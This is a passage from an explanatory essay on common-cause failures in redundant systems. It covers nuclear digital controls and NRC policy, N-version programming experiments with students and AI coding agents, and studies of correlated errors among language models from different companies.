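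Industrial engineers often have no such database. Lagos and Ávila cite IEC 61508 for generic beta factors of roughly 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and note that the factor can be higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. Engineers can also estimate the beta factor with a scoring table. They award points for precautions such as separating the channels, using different technologies and training maintenance staff, then look up the factor for the total. Scoring encourages these precautions, but the resulting percentage is based on expert opinion, and a single site will rarely have enough joint failures to check it.

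### Why software strains the method

Two pumps of the same design wear at different speeds, so a weakness in the design seldom stops both on the same day. Software doesn't wear, so if two copies of a program have the same fault and receive the same input, both will fail, and β for that fault is 100%.

Suppose each channel's hardware fails once in a thousand demands, with β at 5%, and its software fails once in 10,000. Both channels run the same program on the same readings, so a software failure disables both. In a million demands, hardware failures will disable both channels about 51 times and software failures 100 times. Software causes only one in eleven of each channel's failures but about two-thirds of the joint ones. An engineer who applied the hardware's 5% to all failures would estimate about 56 joint failures instead of 151.

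In practice, separate sensors give slightly different readings, so a fault with a very narrow trigger might affect only one channel. Operators can also sometimes make the channels less likely to fail together. If a program fails when its counter runs out, as in Daniels and Tudor's example, two copies started together will fail together, but two copies started a week apart probably won't. Staggering the starts helps only with faults that depend on running time. A faulty formula would still give the same wrong answer in both channels.

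The usual alternative is *design diversity*, building the redundant components differently in the hope that they fail on different occasions. But engineers then have almost no data from which to estimate β. Suppose two different programs each fail once in 10,000 demands, and β is 5%. They will fail together about five times in a million demands, so testers would need about two million demands to see ten joint failures. A real reactor protection system might face one demand a year. Testers can simulate demands, but they will repair the faults they find, and the repaired programs may have a different β. Engineers also can't pool records across plants, as they do for pumps, because each pair of programs is different. Researchers have instead run experiments in which many people write the same program separately.

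In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that nuclear engineers have no agreed method for estimating the reliability of software in digital systems. They propose a method that combines several techniques and includes a version for cases with little data. In their case study, they found that software common-cause failures were improbable and that the digital system made the plant safer than analogue controls would have. Without a record of actual joint failures, it is hard to know how far to trust that result.

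Digital controls can also create dependencies that neither alpha nor beta factors are meant to describe. If one controller operates a pump, a valve and a fan that used to have separate controls, its failure will disable all three. Ma and colleagues point out that people often call this a common-cause failure, although the three machines are not backups for one another. They recommend showing the shared controller explicitly in the plant's risk model. Adjusting the pump's beta factor instead would miss the effect on the valve and the fan.

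### How nuclear regulators treat digital controls

The NRC has not relied on a beta factor for software. In its 1993 policy, it told applicants to assume that common-mode failures would occur in their digital systems, analyse the consequences for each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and show that the plant had enough diversity to cope with them.

In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (Dorman, 2022), the agency's staff proposed letting applicants use risk estimates to show how much protection they needed. In some cases, this could mean having no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved the change in 2023, with edits. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, applicants must still analyse each possible common-cause failure and show that they have prevented it,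 that they can limit its effects, or that it adds little risk. Otherwise, they must provide a diverse backup, which may be automatic or an operator acting in time. The main control room must also have separate manual controls for critical safety functions, unless the applicant justifies another approach. The NRC's *Final Revision to Standard Review Plan Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) updated the guidance for its reviewers.

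The case for flexibility is that digital systems are generally more reliable than ageing analogue ones, and expensive requirements can delay installing them. Bao and colleagues say that engineers had come to believe they must add diversity against every possible common-cause failure, including some that hardly affect the risk of reactor core damage. They also criticise an industry method in which engineers assume the entire digital system fails and then calculate the added risk, because it can hide the safety benefits of going digital.

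But that pessimistic method has the advantage of not needing a beta factor. If a plant can safely lose its whole digital system, engineers do not need to know how likely the loss is. Otherwise, an argument for omitting the backup depends on a low estimate of the probability of software failure, and engineers have not agreed on how to estimate that probability.

The NRC is now considering a further revision to its guidance on the rule that lets plant owners make some changes without prior approval. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that a draft of 17 November removes wording that seemed to stop owners from using this rule to install digital versions of the systems that shut down the reactor and start its emergency equipment. According to the NRC, the old wording "gave a mistaken impression". The draft also makes clear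 that owners can use the guidance on qualitative assessment to address software common-cause failure. The rule's conditions would still apply, but more would depend on the judgement of each plant's engineers.

Whichever route a plant takes, the 2023 policy allows a diverse backup only if the applicant documents why the same failure is unlikely to disable it too. This is fairly easy to show for a hard-wired switch, which runs no software, but much harder for a second computer program, even if different people wrote it.

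## Whether separately written programs fail separately

*N-version programming* relies on the plausible assumption that people who work apart will make different mistakes. N teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. Every version runs on every input, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If three versions fail independently, each once in a thousand uses, two or more will fail together about three times in a million.

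Advocates of multi-version programming expected savings as well as reliability. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions several of their claims. They argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that testers could run huge numbers of tests without working out the right answers, by accepting any answer on which the versions agreed. One suggestion was to buy versions from hobbyist programmers by mail order. Some safety-critical systems already compared the outputs of two programs. On the Airbus A310, the control system for the slats and flaps disconnected itself if its two programs disagreed, and the pilots could land without it. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

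Independence would also reduce the testing needed to support a very low failure rate. Two independent programs that each fail in one hour out of 31,600 would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Testers could support each program's rate with about 95,000 failure-free hours, instead of testing the pair for three billion. But they would have to assume independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at such low rates, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to replace an experiment.

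### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Experiments can test the assumption at higher failure rates, where joint failures are frequent enough to count. Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, asked students in advanced classes to write a small anti-missile program, based on a problem from an aerospace company. The program reads up to 100 points from a simulated radar and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

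Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a version of the program. They were told not to discuss the project, and they worked from a specification that Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared their output with a reference program's. Each run produced 241 results and counted as a failure if any of them was wrong. Because every input represented an unusual event on the radar, they estimated that the million tests equaled about 20 years of use.

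Six of the 27 versions never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times, or just under 1% of the time, and the average was about 700 failures. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 127 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. The gap was proportionally larger for three or more versions, which failed together on 704 inputs when the expected number was less than one. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

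Some pairs of versions were almost useless as backups for each other. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

The shared faults were fairly subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. The fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, because the programs used the check differently, but whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the shared faults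 they had analysed. The student with the most experience of real-time programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, still wrote a version with several faults that also appeared in others.

### The advocates' objections

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answer them point by point, and with some irritation, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

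The critics described the work as casual classroom programming, with too little testing before the versions went into use. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed on average 0.07% of the time, compared with 27% in an experiment by one of the critics. They conceded that the comparison may be unfair, because the other experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs. They also doubted that more testing would have helped much. In a study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that make versions fail together, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases that programmers do.

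Another objection was that UCLA had obtained better results. In its experiment with six versions, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA papers counted matching faults, but a vote depends on matching failures. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the papers did not report how often that happened. Testers later found five more faults in the UCLA versions, two of them identical. These numbers are small, but they fit the suspicion that shared faults are more likely to survive testing.

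The critics also said that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left little room for diversity compared with UCLA's, which ran to 64 pages. This objection seems weak, because much of the longer document specified which algorithms and variables programmers should use. Voting on intermediate results requires this detail, but it also makes the versions more alike. Knight and Leveson's students could choose their own methods.

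The critics had a stronger argument about the definition of failure. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only if a majority of versions make the *same* error. If they disagree, the system can detect the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, since the purpose of voting is to keep it working. Who is right depends on what the system controls. Red signals in Gothenburg delay trains, but an aircraft that needs its flight controls cannot simply stop. And if the only possible answers are yes and no, two versions that are both wrong must give the same answer.

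NASA and four universities gave the best answer to the critics by repeating the experiment with another program. They produced 20 versions, using development methods close to UCLA's, and published the results as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the group, which included one of the critics, also concluded that the versions did not fail independently.

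### Why unconnected programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that teams that have no contact can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, if some inputs are harder than others.

Let q(x) be the chance that a version from a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*. If two teams work entirely separately, the chance that both versions fail on that input is q(x) × q(x). Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

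chance that one version fails = E[q]

chance that both fail = E[q²] = E[q]² + Var(q)

E stands for the average over inputs and Var for the variance. The last step holds because variance is defined as E[q²] − E[q]². The independence calculation includes only the first term, E[q]². Since a variance is never negative, that calculation is too optimistic unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard. On those, one team in ten gets the answer wrong, and on the rest nobody does. Then

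E[q] = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

E[q]² = 0.000001

E[q²] = 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

Each version fails once in a thousand uses, so an engineer who assumed independence would expect them to fail together once in a million uses. They fail together once in 10,000, 100 times as often. If one version has failed, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other also fails is 10% instead of 0.1%. Uncertainty about a shared default rate had the same effect in the mortgage example.

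A third version helps only a little here. On a hard input, at least two of the three versions fail 2.8% of the time, so the majority is wrong on about 280 inputs in a million overall. That is between three and four times better than a single version. If the versions failed independently, the majority would be more than 300 times better.

Eckhardt and Lee's own example has a wider range of difficulty. About 99% of inputs cause no team's program to fail, while the hardest inputs, one in 100,000, cause a tenth of all teams' programs to fail. A single version fails twice in 10,000 uses. If failures were independent, five versions would fail less than once in a billion uses. Because difficulty is uneven, five versions fail only about a hundredth as often as one, and reaching one failure in a billion takes 17 versions.

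Adding versions can do harm when most teams would get an input wrong, because each extra pair makes a wrong majority more likely, as extra judgments did for the data labellers. Eckhardt and Lee thought such inputs were unlikely to dominate, but a misleading specification may produce them, because most readers will misunderstand it in the same way.

The model gives engineers a reason to doubt that separately written programs fail independently, but they can't use it to determine how reliable a given pair is. Measuring q(x) would require many versions of the same program, and a project that pays for two doesn't have enough.

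### Deliberately different methods

The teams in Eckhardt and Lee's model are all drawn from the same population, so they find the same inputs hard. A project manager might instead make the teams work differently, for instance by giving them different programming languages or algorithms. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If teams using method A fail on an input with chance q_A(x), and teams using method B with chance q_B(x), then

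chance that both fail = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, points out that two programs could then, in theory, fail together less often than if they failed independently.

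It is hard, however, for two programs to fail together less often than independence predicts. In the earlier example, suppose each method has its own set of hard inputs, making up 1% of the total. If the sets don't overlap, the programs never fail together. If 1% of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, as would happen by chance, the programs fail together once in a million uses, as independence predicts. If half are, they fail together 50 times in a million. To do better than independence, the methods must therefore share less than 1% of their hard inputs, even though both teams are solving the same problem.

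Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about whether developing diverse software is worthwhile. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used deliberately different development methods for the A320's flight control software, although regulators did not rely on this when they approved the aircraft. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing saw as an important defence against errors in the requirements. This is a serious objection, since a mistake in the requirements would affect every version, however its authors worked.

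### The experiment with AI coding agents

For decades, few projects could afford several versions of the same program. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision, can now produce one cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used such agents to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They requested one program from each of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, using five agents, 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Of these, 48 passed the 200-test acceptance check. Most of the other 21 either never delivered the required program or delivered one that crashed at once.

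On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions made no mistakes, a much better record than the students'. The worst version failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently.

That comparison understates the problem, because most of the 115 come from the one version that failed 10,469 times and would often have coincided with another by chance. If the 13 Pascal versions had failed independently, they would have had about three joint failures among themselves, but they had 419. The Python versions also had 419, as did the Rust versions.

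Most of the faulty versions mishandled the same two conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, the two circles are the same. Otherwise the circle through the points is larger, and it grows without limit as the points approach a straight line.

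For example, take two points 2 km apart and a third point 100 metres to one side of their midpoint. All three fit inside a circle with a radius of 1 km, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 5 km. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle with a radius of 2 km. It would give the right answer for a radius of 6 km or 500 metres, so the fault often does no harm.

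Changing the language or the agent did not reliably prevent the mistake. In 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, both versions failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs. Some disagreements with the reference program were not clear mistakes. The specification doesn't settle how to measure certain angles, and two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different answers in very close cases.

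Ron and colleagues then tested voting in every possible group of three from the 48 versions, 17,296 groups in all. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, but the worst groups still failed 419 times per million.

These averages don't show that the results were almost all-or-nothing. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the versions share the same 419 failures and two others share another ten. On that reading, the 5,406 groups with at least two of the 18 each fail 419 times, another 46 groups fail ten times, and 11,844 never fail. Voting therefore raised the chance of a flawless system from 56% to 68%. Much of the fall in the average came from outvoting the single worst version. The other versions averaged about 173 failures each.

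Larger groups would not help much. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, q is 18/48, or 0.375, on the shared inputs, so voting in fives instead of threes would lower the average only from 131 to about 111.

The acceptance check had little chance of catching such a fault. A program that fails 419 times in a million passes 200 random tests with probability

(1 − 0.000419)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

Testers would need about 7,150 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The 200 tests would have about an 87% chance of catching a fault that causes one failure in a hundred. A short check therefore tends to remove bad programs, which a vote would often have dealt with anyway, but miss rare mistakes that many versions share.

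None of the 11 accepted versions from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. A buyer who had picked one of them would have done better than with a typical vote, but could not have known from the acceptance results which agent to pick. The experiment covers only one specification and one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so another run might rank the agents differently.

### Voting on 224 problems

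Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues cover a much wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They took 224 problems from programming contests, leaving out those that were too easy or too hard to reveal much. Twelve models solved them in five programming languages with three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem.

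A program, or a vote, counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five. The table shows the gain from voting among three programs as a share of the gain that voting would have achieved if each program had kept its own failure rate but failed independently of the others.

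| What the programs had in common | Same for all three | Different for at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Kind of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models made the most difference. Asking for unconventional solutions helped very little, which suggests that Littlewood and Miller's negative covariance would be hard to produce with a prompt. Votes among five did no better by this measure, achieving 44% of the possible gain overall.

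Some combinations were much better than others. Voting among five programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the possible gain. But the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the best single model before paying for several.

They calculated the possible gain as if all of a problem's tests were equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that even programs by unrelated authors would fall short of that gain, so the shortfall does not prove that the models copy one another's reasoning. Failures coincided even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, as one would expect if they coincide partly because some tests are harder than others.

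The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. One problem required programs to work out how values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty solutions failed in 16 patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of its layout. An engineer who compared only the test results might have counted 16 separate mistakes.

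The models in this study are mostly small or old by late 2026 standards, and the stronger ones had less in common with the rest, so newer models may do better. But contest problems have short, precise specifications. Programs for a hospital or a bank must meet vaguer requirements, which their authors have more chances to misunderstand in the same way.

### What a second program is worth

In three experiments of about a million tests each, voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures. The table gives average failures per million tests. The last column is calculated from the failure rates of the single versions.

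| Experiment | Single version | Vote among three | Vote among three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 702 | 37 | 1.1 |
| NASA, 20 versions | 6,000 | 200 | About 110 or less |
| Ron and colleagues, 48 versions | 387 | 131 | 0.3 |

The calculation that assumes independence was most accurate for NASA's versions, which failed most often, and least accurate for the AI agents' versions, which failed least often. Littlewood suggested that shared failures may make up a larger proportion of all failures as programs improve, because ordinary testing removes individual mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, diversity would be least useful in highly reliable programs, which is where engineers most want to rely on it. Three experiments on two problems are too few to settle the question.

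Even so, a second version can be worth its cost. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment with professional programmers in which a backup version masked about 70% of the main version's failures. Testing brings diminishing returns, so making one program three times as reliable could cost more than writing another. Hardly anyone has compared the two approaches directly. A second version also protects against a project that goes unusually badly, as it did against the version that failed 10,469 times.

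An engineer still has to decide how much extra reliability to expect from a second version. Two of the students' versions, chosen at random, failed together about 13 times in a million tests, or 54 times less often than a single version did. Two of the AI agents' versions failed together about 57 times in a million, which is only seven times less often. In the previous section's terms, the beta factors are about 2% and 15%. If the failures had been independent, a second version would have made the students' system about 1,900 times as reliable and the agents' system about 3,800 times as reliable.

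## Whether AI models from different companies make the same mistakes

An organisation can check an AI model's answers against those of a second model from another company. How much that helps depends on how often both models are wrong on the same question, and whether they then give the same wrong answer. Similar mistakes also matter to the people whom models assess. If every employer screens applicants with models that make similar mistakes, an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer will probably be rejected by the rest.

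### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

In the extreme case, every firm in an industry uses the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that each firm can gain by adopting a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own staff, but that the firms can do worse overall when they all adopt it. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and the second firm takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

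For example, suppose an excellent candidate is worth 10 to either firm, an adequate one 2 and a poor one 0. Each firm's interviewers rank the three correctly 70% of the time and in reverse order the other 30%, independently of the other firm's interviewers. An algorithm ranks them correctly 80% of the time, but gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

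| | Other firm uses interviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses interviewers | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up with 5.00 each instead of 5.13. With separate interviewers, the excellent candidate goes unhired only if both sets make a mistake, which happens 9% of the time. With the shared algorithm, a single mistake is enough, which happens 20% of the time.

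The loss from sharing an algorithm is small here. In this example, firms choose to share and end up worse off only when the algorithm's accuracy is between about 78% and 83%. Above that, they gain by sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated a loss of about 4% in one case with three candidates. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

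Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites a result that firms free to choose between shared and independent methods will achieve at least half the best possible total value, and usually much more. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do.

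In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that firms did best with a shared algorithm that averaged all their separate assessments, slightly worse with separate assessments, and worst with an ordinary shared algorithm. So the harm comes from losing information. A shared algorithm can avoid this loss, but its supplier may find it too expensive to collect everything that separate firms would have learned.

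The objection they find most convincing is that a shared system may stop learning. If it wrongly rejects a certain kind of candidate, no firm hires such people, so no firm discovers the mistake. In their simulations, groups that learned separately were better at identifying the better of two options than one group that pooled its experience.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Models from different companies differ, so the theory applies only to the extent that they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

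Questions on the HELM leaderboard have four options, three of them wrong, so two models that each picked a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, which makes chance agreement much rarer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement by chance | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
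| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

More accurate models agreed more often. Kim and colleagues estimated that, on HELM, two models from different companies would agree about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% if both were one standard deviation less accurate. Being from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points, so buying from a different supplier is a weak guarantee of different mistakes. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

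The 60% figure leaves out how often both models are wrong. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent and they choose among three wrong options at random, they will give the same wrong answer to about 0.3% of questions. If instead half of each model's errors fall on the same questions, and the models agree on 60% of those, they will give the same wrong answer to 3% of questions. A user who trusted any answer that both models gave would then accept nine times as many errors as if the models' errors were independent.

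The one-third figure for chance agreement also depends on all the wrong options being equally likely to be chosen. If one of them accounts for three-quarters of the mistakes and the other two split the rest equally, models that choose independently will agree 59% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others.

### AI graders and AI recruiters

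Developers often use one AI model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested this method using the grader's own answers as the answer key. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose a grader is right on 80% of questions and the model it grades is right on 70%. Both are right on 65% and both are wrong on 15%. The grader gives credit for answers that match its own, which include the 65% and any questions where both give the same wrong answer. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions both get wrong, the model scores 70%, which is its true accuracy. If they do so on 60% of those questions, it scores 74%. A model loses marks whenever it is right and the grader is wrong, even if it is better than the grader overall.

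Shared mistakes matter because many methods of estimating rare failures rely on an AI judge. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it grades, it will pass the wrong answers that developers most need to find. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against answers known to be correct.

They also simulated hiring, using 20 language models to rate 60 real résumés for 30 jobs. They first assumed that firms were all hiring for the same job and that each would interview the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used 20 different models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. These figures don't measure mistakes, however, because 20 perfect models would also choose the same quarter.

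A second simulation gave each firm one vacancy and compared the results with human ratings. Among the markets that used AI, firms hired the least suitable people when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from five companies, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly selected models did. Greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety, as it does in the two-firm example once the algorithm is good enough.

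### Forecasts from three companies' models

People often ask AI models questions whose answers nobody knows yet, unlike those on multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known, so Spiro could calculate each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

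Much of that correlation comes from the calculation rather than from shared mistakes, because both errors are computed from the same outcome. If two people each picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1, on questions of which half turned out yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is fair only if those figures come from yes-or-no questions scored in the same way.

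The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Metaculus users' combined forecasts had only about half the models' average squared error, so the models' errors were not all bad luck. Averaging the three models' forecasts would help little because their errors have a correlation of 0.77. It would reduce the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were uncorrelated.

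Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus users' combined forecast before the launch with their combined forecast at least two months after it. The forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

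This is weak evidence that the errors did not spread. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, and in early 2023 they could not have consulted the later models that Spiro tested. He also found that people's errors before ChatGPT existed varied by topic in a similar way to the models' errors. This suggests that the models learned some of their biases from human writing, but the comparison covers only five topics.

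### How much agreement to expect

Researchers disagree about whether figures like these show that models are too similar. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the answer depends on what an analyst counts as normal agreement. (Nikhil Garg is also an author of the study that found 60% agreement.)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. An analyst who knew only this would expect both to be wrong on 4% of questions. But Eckhardt and Lee showed, for separately written programs, that unrelated failures coincide more often when some inputs are harder than others. If a fifth of the questions are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones right but only 20% of the hard ones, both will be wrong on 13% of questions. That is about three times what the analyst expected, but the difference in difficulty fully explains the excess.

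Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from psychological testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. Most of the excess correlation on HELM disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

The adjustment can also hide real similarities, because it infers each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, although those models probably share much of their design and training. Excess correlation appeared once they added other companies' models, because a question that every OpenAI model gets wrong looks hard until some other model gets it right. They proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They could not decide whether HELM's models are too alike, but they concluded that some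 models on Hugging Face are, in groups that seem to follow who developed them.

Someone buying a backup model can ignore much of this dispute. In the example above, when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 65% of the time, so it is a poor backup whether the cause is hard questions or similar training. The baseline matters more to a developer who hopes to reduce joint errors by varying the training data, because that may do little about questions that are hard for every model.

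Models can also be alike without all failing the same person. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks. They found real similarity between the models, but few cases in which a person had no chance with any of them. Suppose a fifth of qualified applicants have unusual résumés, and each model wrongly rejects a random half of this group and no other qualified applicants. An applicant wrongly rejected by one model then has a 50% chance of rejection by the next, five times the average rate. Yet if there were ten such models, only about one qualified applicant in 5,000 would be rejected by all of them.

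### Choosing and training models that fail separately

A cheap way to predict which models fail together could help a buyer choose a second model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts using a file compressor, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. To remove the effects of length and how often each character appears, they compared the results with those for shuffled versions of the same answers.

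Pairs of models with less in common by this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten sets of test questions, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, and it weakened to about −0.13 and −0.11 when the researchers measured similarity of meaning in two other ways, so the measure would be a poor basis for rejecting any particular pair.

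It was more useful for choosing teams. When five models voted and at least three had to agree, teams chosen for variety gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable teams. The varied teams also gave slightly more correct answers. Choosing teams this way needs no answer key, which would help a hospital that has plenty of letters but no record of which summaries are wrong.

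Developers might instead train models to fail on different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether several yes-or-no predictors trained on the same data can avoid making the same mistakes. This depends on the cause of the mistake. Some mistakes come from random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. When a mistake has this cause, retraining with new random choices can produce a model that gets the case right.

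Let *q* be the chance that a single training run gets a particular case wrong, which must be below one half. Let ρ be the largest chance that a new sample of data would change the prediction if the random choices stayed the same. For at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that all of *k* training runs get the case wrong is at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

When *q* is 5% and ρ is 1%, the chance that all three runs fail is at most 0.8% for at least 90% of datasets. But training methods this stable need far more data. Cohen and colleagues say it is usually more practical to split a larger dataset and train each model on a separate part.

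Retraining does not help when the data lack the necessary information. Suppose infants make up one in 1,000 patients. A dataset of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of containing no infants. If it contains none, every model trained on it may make the same mistake about them. With 7,000 patients, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may well share such gaps, although the proof does not cover language models.

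### Warnings from financial regulators

In finance, firms that use similar models may buy and sell the same things at the same time. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike in a crisis, making shocks worse. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in its 2024 annual economic report that reliance on the same few algorithms could worsen herding, runs and fire sales, in which firms have to sell quickly at falling prices.

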